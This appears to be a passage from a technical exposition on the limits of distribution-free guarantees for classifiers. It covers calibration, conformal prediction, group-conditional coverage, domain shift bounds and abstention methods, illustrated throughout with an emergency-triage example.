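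Suppose every patient has a 10% chance of being urgent, and the hospital wants intervals that contain the patient's true probability 95% of the time. Barber's theorem implies that the average width of these intervals must be at least 75 percentage points, however many labelled cases the hospital has. As with the Bayes error, data without repeated records cannot rule out that each record has a fixed label, with a random 10% of records urgent. Each patient's true probability would then be 0 or 1, so the interval has to contain the patient's actual label 95% of the time. If every patient had a 50% chance of being urgent, the minimum average width would be 95 points. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the mean or median outcome of patients with a given record.

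Calibration is a less demanding goal. A system's probabilities are calibrated if, among all patients to whom it assigns 10%, 10% are urgent, and likewise for every other value. A system can be calibrated without telling patients apart. If 5% of a hospital's patients are urgent, assigning 5% to everyone there is perfectly calibrated.

Even so, *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that some popular ways of correcting a classifier's scores cannot guarantee calibration for every population. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, for example, never give two different scores the same corrected value. If scores never repeat, the hospital sees at most one patient at each value, so it has the same problem as with individual records. At 95% confidence, no margin of error below 22.5 percentage points is valid for every classifier and population, however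 large the calibration set.

Sorting the scores into a fixed number of bins avoids the problem, because each bin can contain many patients. Let $\hat\pi_b$ be the share of urgent patients among the $N_b$ calibration cases in bin *b*, and let $\pi_b$ be the true share. Gupta and colleagues show that with *B* bins and probability at least 1 − α, every bin satisfies

$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\pi_b(1-\hat\pi_b)\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}.$$

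With ten bins and 95% confidence, the margin for a bin in which 5% of patients are urgent is about 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about one point with 10,000. The 5% rate is still an average over the bin, which may contain some patients with a 1% risk and others with a 20% risk.

### Separate guarantees for labels and age bands

The rank argument also works within a group, so the hospital can calibrate each group separately. Vovk's label-conditional method gives each label its own threshold. It compares a new patient's score for "urgent" only with the scores of urgent calibration patients. The set then omits "urgent" for at most a fraction α of urgent patients, on average over calibration sets. In the email experiment, this method brought the error rates to 5.10% for genuine email and 5.15% for spam.

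For a miss rate of at most 1%, the hospital needs at least 99 urgent calibration patients. With exactly 99, the threshold is their largest score, and the resulting miss rate has up to a 37% chance of exceeding 1%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, the hospital needs 299 urgent patients, the same number as for an error-free held-out test.

Suppose the hospital wants this guarantee in each of ten age bands, each with a tenth of the emergencies. The table gives the smallest calibration sets with which the system can ever leave out "urgent".

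| Guarantee that at most 1% of emergencies are missed | Urgent patients | Arrivals at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, on average over calibration sets | 99 | 1,980 |
| Overall, with 95% confidence | 299 | 5,980 |
| In each age band, on average over calibration sets | 990 | 19,800 |
| In all ten age bands at once, with 95% confidence | 5,280 | 105,600 |

The last row requires 99.5% confidence in each band, which takes 528 emergencies per band. If the youngest band had only 2% of the emergencies, the hospital would need about 528,000 arrivals to find enough of them. Even with that much data, the system may not be useful. The threshold is the largest score in the band, so one unusual emergency could force the system to include "urgent" for almost everybody of that age.

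If a band has fewer than 99 emergencies, split conformal prediction includes "urgent" for every patient in it. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that any non-random rule must do the same if it uses only the band's own cases, ignores their order and must always be valid. Suppose there are 98 calibration emergencies and one new one, and exactly one of the 99 has an extremely high score. The new patient has that score with probability 1/99, and in that case the hospital has seen only ordinary scores. Leaving out "urgent" in that case would put the error rate above 1%. The proof does not rule out methods that pool data from several age bands.

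Aldirawi and Guo also show that such rules can be more cautious than necessary because ranks are whole numbers. With 198 emergencies in a band, the threshold is still the largest score, so the average miss rate is about 0.5%. With one more emergency, the hospital can use the second-largest score, and the average rises to the permitted 1%.

A triage scale with more labels needs more data. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study guarantees that hold for all *K* labels at once. With five urgency levels, a 5% error rate at each level and 95% confidence overall, their procedure cannot exclude a level for any patient without at least 104 cases of that level. They also prove that locating all the score thresholds to within a small tolerance ε takes a total number of cases proportional to *K* log *K*/ε²,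 if the hospital fixes the number of cases for each label in advance and the scores are well behaved near the thresholds.

Equalizing error rates across groups has another drawback when some groups are harder to diagnose. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 10% for patients over 80 and 2% for everyone else. An argument in *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) implies that a system that gives every patient one label can equalize the two rates only if both are at least 10%. Conformal prediction can achieve error rates below 10% in both groups by returning both labels more often for patients over 80, but doctors must then assess more of those patients.

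Than also claims that finite data alone can force unequal error rates, even if a perfect classifier exists, but the theorem does not show this. In the theorem, the expected ratio between two groups' error rates is at least 1/4 in the worst case, and equal error rates satisfy that bound because their ratio is 1.

### Overlapping groups

Age bands do not overlap, but other groups can. One patient can be over 75, diabetic and on blood thinners. Ten yes-or-no conditions like these divide patients into 1,024 combinations. To guarantee an average miss rate of 1% in each combination, the hospital would need data from at least 101,376 emergencies, which would take about two million arrivals to collect, even if every combination were equally common.

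Aldirawi and Guo avoid this by calibrating one threshold for each of the ten groups as a whole. The system then returns every label allowed by the threshold for at least one of the patient's groups. Adding labels to a set cannot create an error, so the guarantee holds in every group. Each group needs only 99 emergencies, and each emergency counts towards every group the patient belongs to.

The resulting sets may be larger than necessary, and more data does not always help. Aldirawi and Guo study an example with three ordered labels, where the loss is the distance between the true label and the nearest label in the set. They define two overlapping groups by the true label and allow an average loss of 0.10 in each. Under their assumptions, the average loss in at least one group is no more than 0.06, even with unlimited data. The alternative is to calibrate the final sets directly, with one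 threshold high enough for every group. This gives smaller sets in the example, but a single threshold can make some sets larger than necessary when groups differ. Neither approach was always better in their experiments.

Some families contain infinitely many groups, such as all groups of patients whose records lie within any chosen distance of any chosen record. For such families, Barber and colleagues use the VC dimension, applied to groups instead of classifiers. With 20 measurements per patient, the distance-based family has a VC dimension of 21. Their method calculates a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new patient and uses the highest. For numerical outcomes, they prove that the resulting ranges are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group. For some families with a VC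 dimension more than twice the total number of labelled cases, no method can do essentially better than one that covers all groups of the required size.

Another approach replaces groups with weights. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains that a method can be designed to target the right error rate under each of many weighted averages over patients. A weight of 1 for diabetic patients and 0 for everyone else gives a guarantee for diabetic patients, while weights that fall gradually with distance from age 60 give one for patients of about that age. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) tested two methods of this type in simulations with four overlapping groups. Both methods' prediction sets contained the true outcome at close to the intended rate in every group, and ordinary split conformal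 prediction did worse. However, the methods could adjust separately for each of the 16 combinations of groups. This would be much harder with ten conditions, which have 1,024 combinations.

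## What happens to a guarantee when the population changes?

A guarantee based on one hospital's patients holds at another hospital only if some assumption links the two populations. Several assumptions give a bound on the new error rate, but unlabelled records from the new hospital cannot fully confirm any of them. Testing the classifier on a few hundred labelled emergencies from the new hospital removes the need for these assumptions.

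Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that most guarantees in learning theory assume an unchanging environment. Even at the same hospital, a new housing estate or a new virus can change which patients come in within a year.

### Three kinds of change

*P* is the population at the first hospital, where the vendor has labelled cases, and *Q* is the population at the second, where the vendor has only unlabelled records.

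Under covariate shift, the mix of records changes, but patients with the same record are as likely to be urgent as before. This could happen at a second hospital that serves more elderly people, if an 80-year-old with a given record faces the same risk at both. Under label shift, the share of urgent patients changes, but the mix of records within each group, urgent and non-urgent, stays the same. For example, ambulances might start bringing in twice as many emergencies of the usual kinds. The relation between record and label can also change. For example, an oxygen reading that signals danger at sea level can be ordinary in a mountain town.

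The table applies the first two assumptions to the earlier example with four possible records. The vendor knows the first three columns of numbers. The last two columns show how many patients at the second hospital would be urgent under each assumption.

| Record | Patients, first hospital | Urgent, first hospital | Patients, second hospital | Urgent there under covariate shift | Urgent there under label shift |
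|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, low blood pressure | 300 | 240 | 525 | 420 | 468 |
| Chest pain, normal vital signs | 1,000 | 100 | 1,050 | 105 | 195 |
| Fever, fast heart rate | 700 | 140 | 805 | 161 | 273 |
| Minor injury, normal vital signs | 8,000 | 20 | 7,620 | 19 | 39 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 705 | 975 |

Both assumptions fit the vendor's data perfectly, but they disagree about 270 emergencies.

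### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that 10% of patients at the second hospital have a presentation that never occurs at the first, perhaps because of a chemical used in a local factory. It could be that all of these patients are urgent, or that none are. The labelled cases from the first hospital and the unlabelled records from the second would look the same either way, however many of those records the vendor collects.

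A classifier built from these data must therefore treat the unfamiliar patients the same way in both worlds. If it labels a fraction *q* of them urgent, the unfamiliar patients it misclassifies make up 10% × (1 − *q*) of all patients in the first world and 10% × *q* in the second. These add up to 10%, so at least one is 5% or more. So any classifier that always gives an answer has an error rate of at least 5% in at least one of the worlds.

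If the relation between record and label can change without limit, the same argument applies to every patient, including those with familiar records. The classifier is then wrong at least half the time under some possible relation. A system that can recognize unfamiliar patients can avoid errors on them by abstaining. It can also label them all urgent, which misses none of their emergencies but could add false alarms for 10% of arrivals.

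The two worlds illustrate the earlier theorem from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If someone knows *P* completely and knows how common each record is under *Q*, they still need assumptions about the shift to work out every classifier's error rate at the second hospital. Those assumptions must leave exactly one possible risk of urgency for each record there.

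If the assumptions determine the risk that each record is urgent, averaging over records gives the classifier's error rate. If two sets of risks remain possible, the data do not determine the error rate of some classifiers. For example, a classifier that answers "non-urgent" wherever the first set gives a higher risk and "urgent" wherever the second does has a higher error rate under the first set than under the second.

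Some classifiers are exceptions. If a classifier labels exactly half of the unfamiliar patients urgent, the unfamiliar patients it mislabels make up 5% of all patients in both worlds, so the vendor would know its error rate without knowing which world is real.

The same paper proposes a method of estimating accuracy without new labels. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of the first hospital's cases below it equals the error rate there. The share of the second hospital's records below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. On four image datasets, these estimates were off by an average of 4 to 10 percentage points when the new images belonged to the same subcategories as the training images, and by 7 to 18 points when they belonged to subcategories absent from the training data. The theorem gives reason to expect such errors, because the method would give the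 same estimate in both of the worlds described above.

### How much can the error rate grow?

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that the classifier *h* mislabels the next patient, so

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(h)\le \mathrm{er}_P(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the error rate at the first hospital is 1% and the distance between the two patient populations is 3%, the error rate at the second hospital is at most 4%. This bound is a weak limit on missed emergencies. Urgent patients make up 5% of the total, so if three in five emergencies started to look different, the distance would be only 3%, but the share of emergencies missed could rise by 60 percentage points.

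The second bound assumes that no kind of case, meaning a record together with its label, becomes more than *M* times as common. Then

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(h)\le M\cdot \mathrm{er}_P(h).$$

When *M* is 2, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 2%. The same bound applies to the miss rate if *M* compares urgent patients at the two hospitals. To guarantee a miss rate below 1% at the second hospital when *M* is 2, the vendor has to show a rate below 0.5% at the first, which requires testing 598 urgent patients without a miss instead of 299. If even one kind of emergency occurs at the second hospital but never at the first, *M* is infinite.

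Both bounds involve labels, which the vendor does not have for the second hospital. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that even without labels, the total variation distance between arbitrary populations cannot be estimated accurately from samples. If records never repeat, for example, samples from the two hospitals share no records, whether the populations are identical or completely different.

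They therefore use a distance that depends on the class of rules. For any two rules in the class, compare how often they disagree at each hospital. The largest difference over all pairs of rules is $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, half of what they call the divergence. Every rule *h* in the class then satisfies

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(h)\le \mathrm{er}_P(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'}\big[\mathrm{er}_P(h')+\mathrm{er}_Q(h')\big].$$

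The proof compares *h* with the rule *h*\* that has the lowest combined error rate at the two hospitals. At the second hospital, *h* can be wrong only when *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ higher than at the first hospital. At the first hospital, they disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

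Two heart-rate thresholds disagree only about patients whose heart rates lie between them. The divergence term is therefore the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of patients within any range of heart rates. Suppose this difference is 2 percentage points and the learned threshold is wrong for 4% of patients at the first hospital. Suppose also that the best single threshold for both hospitals is wrong for 4% of patients at the first and 5% at the second. The bound on the learned threshold's error rate at the second hospital is then 4 + 2 + (4 + 5) = 15%. If 5% of patients there are urgent, this is three times the error rate of labelling everyone non-urgent.

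The vendor can estimate the divergence by training a rule to guess which hospital a record came from. For heart-rate thresholds, this rule may use only whether the heart rate falls within some range. If the best such rule is right 51% of the time on equal numbers of records from each hospital, the divergence term is 2 × 0.51 − 1, or 2 percentage points. If training fails to find the best rule, the hospitals will seem more alike than they are, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding it is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes of rules. Their theorem also adds a term to the bound for sampling error. For thresholds at 95% confidence, this term is 19 points with 10,000 records from each hospital and 2.3 points with a million from each.

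Unlabelled data cannot reveal λ. If the second hospital had the same records as the first but with every label reversed, the divergence would be zero, but every rule's two error rates would add up to 100%, so λ would be 1 and the bound would be useless. Without labels from the second hospital, this case would look identical to one in which the labels had not changed.

### Correcting for a known kind of shift

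Under covariate shift, the vendor can calculate the new error rate by counting each labelled case from the first hospital more or less heavily. The weight of a record is how many times as common it is at the second hospital:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\mathbf 1\{h(x)\ne y\}\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

In the table, each patient with chest pain and low blood pressure counts as 525/300 = 1.75 patients. The triage rule that labels the first three groups urgent has an error rate of 15.4% at the first hospital, and reweighting gives 17.1% at the second.

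Larger weights require more data, because a few heavily weighted patients can dominate the result. With weights of up to 1.75, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 46,000 held-out patients for a margin of one percentage point, compared with 15,000 without weights. The calculation also assumes that the vendor knows the weights exactly. When records never repeat, the vendor cannot find the weights by counting and has to assume something about how they vary.

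Conformal prediction allows a similar correction. According to Han and colleagues, Ryan Tibshirani and others extended its guarantee to covariate shift in 2019 for cases where the weights are known. The original proof relied on the new patient being equally likely to have any rank among the calibration cases. Under covariate shift, the chance that a particular member of the combined group of calibration cases and new patient is the new patient is proportional to that member's weight, so the threshold has to use weighted ranks. Suppose there are 19 calibration cases, each with a weight of 1, and the new patient has a weight of 2. The new patient's share of the total weight is then 2/21, or 9.5%, which is more than the permitted 5%, so the system returns both labels. It would need at least 38 calibration cases to leave out a label for this patient.

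Label shift calls for a different correction. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so a guarantee about missed emergencies carries over unchanged. The overall error rate and the predictive values depend on the share of urgent patients, π, which the vendor can work out from the classifier's own output. If *r* is the share of patients whom it labels urgent at the second hospital, then

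$$r=\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The triage rule has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 84%, and it labels a fraction *r* = 23.8% of the second hospital's patients urgent. The estimated fraction of patients who are actually urgent, π, is therefore (0.238 − 0.16)/(0.96 − 0.16) = 9.75%, which gives an error rate of 14.8%. An error of one percentage point in *r* would change the estimate of π by 1.25 points. The method fails if a classifier labels urgent and non-urgent patients "urgent" equally often, because *r* then doesn't depend on π.

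The same data therefore imply an error rate of 17.1% under covariate shift and 14.8% under label shift. For the rule that labels only the first group urgent, the error rate is lower under covariate shift (3.9%) than under label shift (5.6%). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* uses an example of this type, with records that follow two bell curves, to show that no single method works for both kinds of shift. The paper also claims that the two estimates differ for every classifier in that example, but its proof contains a sign error and misses some exceptions. As in the table, the difference is positive for some rules and negative for others, and it is zero at a threshold in between. The paper's main conclusion does not depend on this claim.

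Unlabelled records from the new hospital can sometimes rule out label shift, because under label shift they must be a mixture of the urgent and non-urgent patterns seen at the first hospital. Even if they fit this description, that does not confirm label shift, because covariate shift allows any mix of the kinds of record seen at the first hospital and so could explain the same data.

The label shift assumption also excludes some changes that happen in practice. Lang and Liu (2025) give the example of COVID-19 in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*. After the pandemic began, patients with a known disease could have a different pattern of symptoms. Lang and Liu replace label shift with a weaker assumption, that the frequency of each record changes by the same factor among urgent and non-urgent patients. Fever might become twice as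 common in both groups, for instance. They prove that, under some further conditions, the vendor's data still determine the share of urgent patients and the risk for each record. The assumption requires each record to be as strong a sign of urgency as before, so it does not cover the mountain town.

### Similar records are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three plausible assumptions for training a good classifier for the second hospital without labels from it: the records at the two hospitals are similar, some rule in the class has a low error rate at both, and covariate shift holds. The paper proves that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success for any learning program.

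The unfamiliar patients from the factory town show why similar records matter. In each of the two worlds, a rich enough class contains a rule that works at both hospitals. Covariate shift also holds, because a record that never occurs at the first hospital cannot violate it. Some definitions exclude this case by requiring every record at the second hospital to be possible at the first.

An artificial example shows why the guarantee needs a rule that works at both hospitals. Suppose the first hospital's monitors display only even heart rates and the second's only odd ones, and the class consists of heart-rate thresholds. Every range of heart rates can contain nearly the same share of patients at both hospitals, so the divergence is small. Covariate shift holds because the hospitals have no record in common. But the vendor's data would look the same whether the labels at the second hospital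 followed the first hospital's threshold or were exactly reversed.

The theorems also show that reweighting the training cases to match the second hospital can greatly improve the learned classifier in one problem and make it much worse in another, even when the two problems look identical from the available data. This affects training, but the formula for evaluating a finished classifier remains correct if covariate shift holds and the weights are known.

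Even when the assumptions make learning possible, it may take a great deal of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that under very strong assumptions, including that a small class of rules contains a perfect one, the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible records grows. In some settings, though, most of these cases can be unlabelled records from the second hospital, which cost much less than reviewed charts.

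Another approach is to train a network to convert records into features that have the same distribution at both hospitals. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the distributions match and the classifier does well on the source population but fails on the new one. A difference in the share of urgent patients can alone cause errors, because a classifier using features with identical distributions labels the same share of patients urgent at both hospitals. If the true shares are 5% and 9.75%, its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 4.75%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring identical distributions is often far too strict, and bases its own bound on how much of the new population the source population covers.

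### When does the second hospital need to supply labels?

Bounds based on the distance between populations can also be too pessimistic. A classifier may work well on records unlike any in its training data if it relies on something that has not changed. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) study when a learning program can identify what to rely on. The program chooses from a set of feature maps, which convert a record into features, and then labels each patient by the most similar past cases.

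The assumption is that at least one map keeps all the information needed for the best classification at the first hospital, places every patient from the second hospital close to some patient from the first, and places patients close together only if they have the same best label, whichever hospital they attend.

For a simple example, suppose a classifier can use either heart rate or oxygen level, and at least one of them has all three properties. What the vendor needs depends on how the other measurement behaves:

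- If only oxygen level predicts urgency at the first hospital, the labelled cases from there are enough to rule out heart rate.
- If both predict urgency there, but many patients at the second hospital have heart rates far outside the familiar range, unlabelled records from the second hospital rule out heart rate.
- If both predict urgency at the first hospital and both have familiar values at the second, but they give different answers for some patients there, only labels can settle which one to use.

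Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these conditions are close to exact. If a map passes every check the available data allow but lacks one of the three properties, any learning program will fail on some problem that meets the same basic assumption. When the program has only labelled cases from the first hospital, that problem can be almost identical to one on which it succeeds.

When labels are necessary, the vendor may need only a few, because their only use is to identify the right map. If exactly one of the two measurements classifies perfectly at the second hospital, one labelled patient for whom the two give different classifications is enough. In general, the sufficient number of labels grows with the complexity of the set of maps. If each map selects *K* of *D* measurements, that complexity is at most *K* log *D*, so adding many irrelevant measurements requires few extra labels.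 The theorems do not establish how many cases from the first hospital are enough, and the vendor still has to justify the assumption that a suitable map exists.

If the vendor has some labelled patients from the second hospital, but too few to train on alone, Ben-David and colleagues suggest minimizing a weighted average of the error rates at the two hospitals. Giving the second hospital a weight of α reduces the possible mismatch to (1 − α) times the sum of the divergence term and λ. In the heart-rate example that sum is 11 percentage points, so a weight of 0.8 reduces it to 2.2. The vendor cannot also use these patients as test cases.

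If the test patients come from the second hospital, a guarantee for the finished classifier requires no assumption about the shift. The earlier test can be repeated there with 299 urgent patients, whatever happened at the first hospital. The result applies only while the second hospital's population stays the same, which is a reason to monitor the system.

Prediction sets need labels from the second hospital too. Han and colleagues proved in July 2026 that, if the shift is unrestricted, a method without such labels can guarantee an error rate for each label only by returning larger sets than necessary in some populations. In triage, any group of patients at the second hospital could contain all the emergencies or all the non-urgent patients, and both possibilities are consistent with the data. As in Vovk's argument about individual records, a method that limits both error rates to 1% must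 therefore return both labels for at least 98% of patients.

Labelled patients from the second hospital remove this problem. To keep the error rate for each of the two labels at or below 1%, with 95% confidence that both limits hold, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 437 urgent and 437 non-urgent patients before it can leave either label out of a prediction set. At 5% prevalence, collecting the urgent patients would take about 8,700 arrivals. The sets may still be large. In an experiment on recognizing 60 human actions performed by new people, 74 cases per action were enough for the procedure to set finite thresholds at a permitted error rate of 10%. With 79 cases per action, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same data, which lacks the joint confidence guarantee. With 149 cases, they were 2.25 times as large.

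Their other experiments show how unevenly a guarantee can fail without new labels. They calibrated an image classifier on clip art so that its prediction sets would include the true label 90% of the time, then used it on photographs. The sets included the true label 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst of 65 classes. Calibrating each class separately on the clip art raised the worst-class figure to 86.4%. Separate calibration did not help when the change was between motion recordings made with different sensors. The prediction sets then included the true action only about half the time overall, and almost never for the worst action.

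## Can a classifier detect that its guarantee has lapsed?

A system can use unlabelled records to detect that current patients differ from those in its training data, and can then abstain or raise an alarm. But if patients whose records resemble the training data have become more likely to be urgent, the hospital can detect this only by obtaining true labels for current patients, including some whom the classifier labelled non-urgent.

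### Abstaining on unfamiliar patients

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a learner that has labelled cases from one population and unlabelled records from another, such as the two hospitals in the previous section. It returns a classifier and a set of records on which the classifier answers. On all other records, the system abstains. The aim is to keep two rates low:

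- the share of patients at the second hospital who get a wrong answer
- the share of patients at the first hospital on whom the system would abstain.

The abstention rate at the second hospital can reach 100%, because the system should abstain on every record if all of them are unfamiliar. But the rate exceeds the first hospital's by at most the total variation distance between the two populations of records.

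The main guarantee assumes that one rule in the class gives the true label of every patient at both hospitals. The algorithm, called Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier *h* that makes no errors on the labelled cases.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with *h* on every labelled case, but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new records, counting only those on which the system still answers.
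3. If such a rule exists, abstain wherever the two disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose heart rate alone determines urgency. In the training data, the highest heart rate of a non-urgent patient is 118 and the lowest of an urgent patient is 123. *h* puts the threshold at 120, but a threshold of 123 fits the data equally well. If 3% of the second hospital's patients have heart rates from 120 to 122 and ε is 1%, the system abstains on those patients.

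The true rule is in the class and agrees with *h* on every labelled case, so if *h* were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new records, the search would find a suitable rule and continue. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new records, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The system never abstains on a training record, so it rarely abstains on other patients from the first hospital.

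With *n* labelled cases, *n* new records and a class of VC dimension *d*, the error rate is at most 2ε\* and the abstention rate at most ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For heart-rate thresholds at 95% confidence, 10,000 cases and 10,000 new records give limits of 19% for errors and 9% for abstentions. With a million of each, the limits fall to 2.2% and 1.1%. Without a shift, the error would fall roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when there is a shift, no learner can improve on the square root of *d*/*n* for some classes, apart from logarithmic factors.

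Rejectron needs a batch of new records, but the hospital cannot delay triage until it has one. The hospital could run Rejectron on last month's records and use the result this month, if the population does not change again in the meantime.

Examining records as a batch helps because a record that looks ordinary alone may belong to an unusual cluster. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues found letters that a classifier got wrong and added thousands of nearly identical copies to the test data. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that uses only the training data to learn when to abstain, failed on these copies. A simple version of the new approach, which trains a second classifier to distinguish old records from new ones, achieved low error while rarely abstaining on normal letters. The researchers also warn that the classifier may abstain mostly on groups missing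 from the training data, and that collecting better data for those groups is preferable.

### When no rule is perfect

Overlapping diagnoses rule out a perfect rule. Suppose instead that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most η at both hospitals. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that there is a class with a VC dimension of 1 for which every learner, with any amount of data, faces some pair of populations where

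$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error rate at the second hospital}+\text{abstention rate at the first}\big]\ \ge\ \sqrt{\eta/8}.$$

If η is 1%, the two rates add up to at least 3.5% on average.

A simple example gives an even higher total. Suppose that ten minor complaints each account for 1% of the first hospital's patients, and that none of its patients is urgent. At the second hospital, each complaint accounts for 10% of patients, and exactly one of them is always urgent because of some local cause. A rule that labels only this complaint urgent is wrong for 1% of patients at the first hospital and for none at the second, but the data don't show which complaint this is.

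For each complaint, the system can abstain, which adds one percentage point to the abstention rate at the first hospital. Answering "non-urgent" instead has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong for 10% of the second hospital's patients, so it adds one point to the expected error rate. Answering "urgent" adds more. The two rates therefore add up to at least 10% (the square root of η) on average, so at least one of them must be 5% or more.

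Rejectron's own guarantee is much weaker. With η at 1% for both hospitals and unlimited data, it permits an error rate of about 30% and an abstention rate of about 57%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) prove a better bound in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* for training records that follow certain known distributions. The error rate is at most about 11% if the system may abstain on 20% of the first hospital's patients and the best rule is wrong for 1% of patients at each hospital.

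### Raising an alarm for the whole population

Rejectron also requires a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the new population as a whole. The learner either raises an alarm or returns a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability: any classifier it returns has an error rate of at most ε at the second hospital, and it raises no alarm if records there have the same distribution as at the first. It may raise an alarm for a harmless shift.

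In the main method, the learner averages every product of up to *k* measurements over the second hospital's patients, and raises an alarm if any average differs noticeably from its value in the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training labels and classifies patients by the polynomial's sign.

This works if two polynomials of degree *k* enclose the true rule, one never above it and the other never below it, and the average squared gap between them is small at the first hospital. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, its average is also small at the second hospital, and the fitted polynomial remains accurate there.

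The table gives the main results of Klivans and colleagues for *d* measurements. Log-concave distributions are a broad family that includes the normal distribution.

| Class of rules | Distribution of training records | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules with the cutoff at the centre of the data | Standardized log-concave | Polynomial in *d* and 1/ε |
| All linear rules, if one is perfect | Standard normal | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
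| All linear rules, even if none is perfect | Standard normal, or uniform yes-or-no answers | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Patients who satisfy *ℓ* linear rules at once | Standard normal, or uniform yes-or-no answers | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size *s* | Uniform yes-or-no answers | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

With 20 measurements and an ε of 1%, the second row gives roughly a million steps, ignoring constants, and the third gives a number with 13,000 digits. The alarm makes learning much slower for some classes, such as monotone rules, in which changing an answer from "no" to "yes" never makes a patient less urgent. Ordinary learning of these rules takes time exponential in about the square root of *d*, but any learner that meets both conditions takes time exponential in *d* itself.

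The second hospital's records may follow any distribution, but the first hospital's must follow the one in the table. Real triage records don't follow that distribution, since vital signs are correlated and often skewed. When no rule is perfect, the guaranteed error bound also loosens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, where λ is the lowest combined error rate of any single rule at the two hospitals. The learner cannot determine λ from unlabelled records, so it raises no alarm if only the labels change.

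Later work has extended the method to more classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) covers predicting numbers and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider rules that list combinations of findings, such as "chest pain and sweating, or fever and confusion". Their algorithm decides patient by patient when to abstain. For *s* combinations, uniform yes-or-no answers and a constant error rate, it reduces the time needed from about $d^{\sqrt s}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$.

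Fast algorithms need assumptions about the training records. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without such assumptions, raising an alarm for the whole population is computationally as hard as abstaining patient by patient. If a learner raises an alarm after examining *m* records, its behaviour can be turned into a test that identifies, slightly better than chance, which of the two hospitals a single record came from. The paper's algorithm applies such tests repeatedly to divide the records into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only new patients, and uses the learner's classifier in regions where the learner raises no alarm.

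Even for linear rules, a fast learner of this kind would therefore also solve the long-standing problem of learning lists of combinations from arbitrary data, which most researchers consider intractable. The difficulty disappears for linear rules if the learner can request labels for records it chooses before it sees the new population, but in triage this would require doctors to judge invented patients.

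Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improves the guarantee when no rule is perfect. The standard version permits an error rate of λ plus the lowest error rate at the first hospital. If nothing has shifted and the best rule errs on 4% of patients, this comes to 12%, although ordinary learning would get close to 4%. His criterion compares, for every rule *f* in the class, how often the classifier *h* disagrees with *f* on the new records and how often *f* is wrong on the old cases. Let *s* be the largest amount by which the first figure exceeds the second. Then

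$$\mathrm{er}_Q(h)\le s+\lambda .$$

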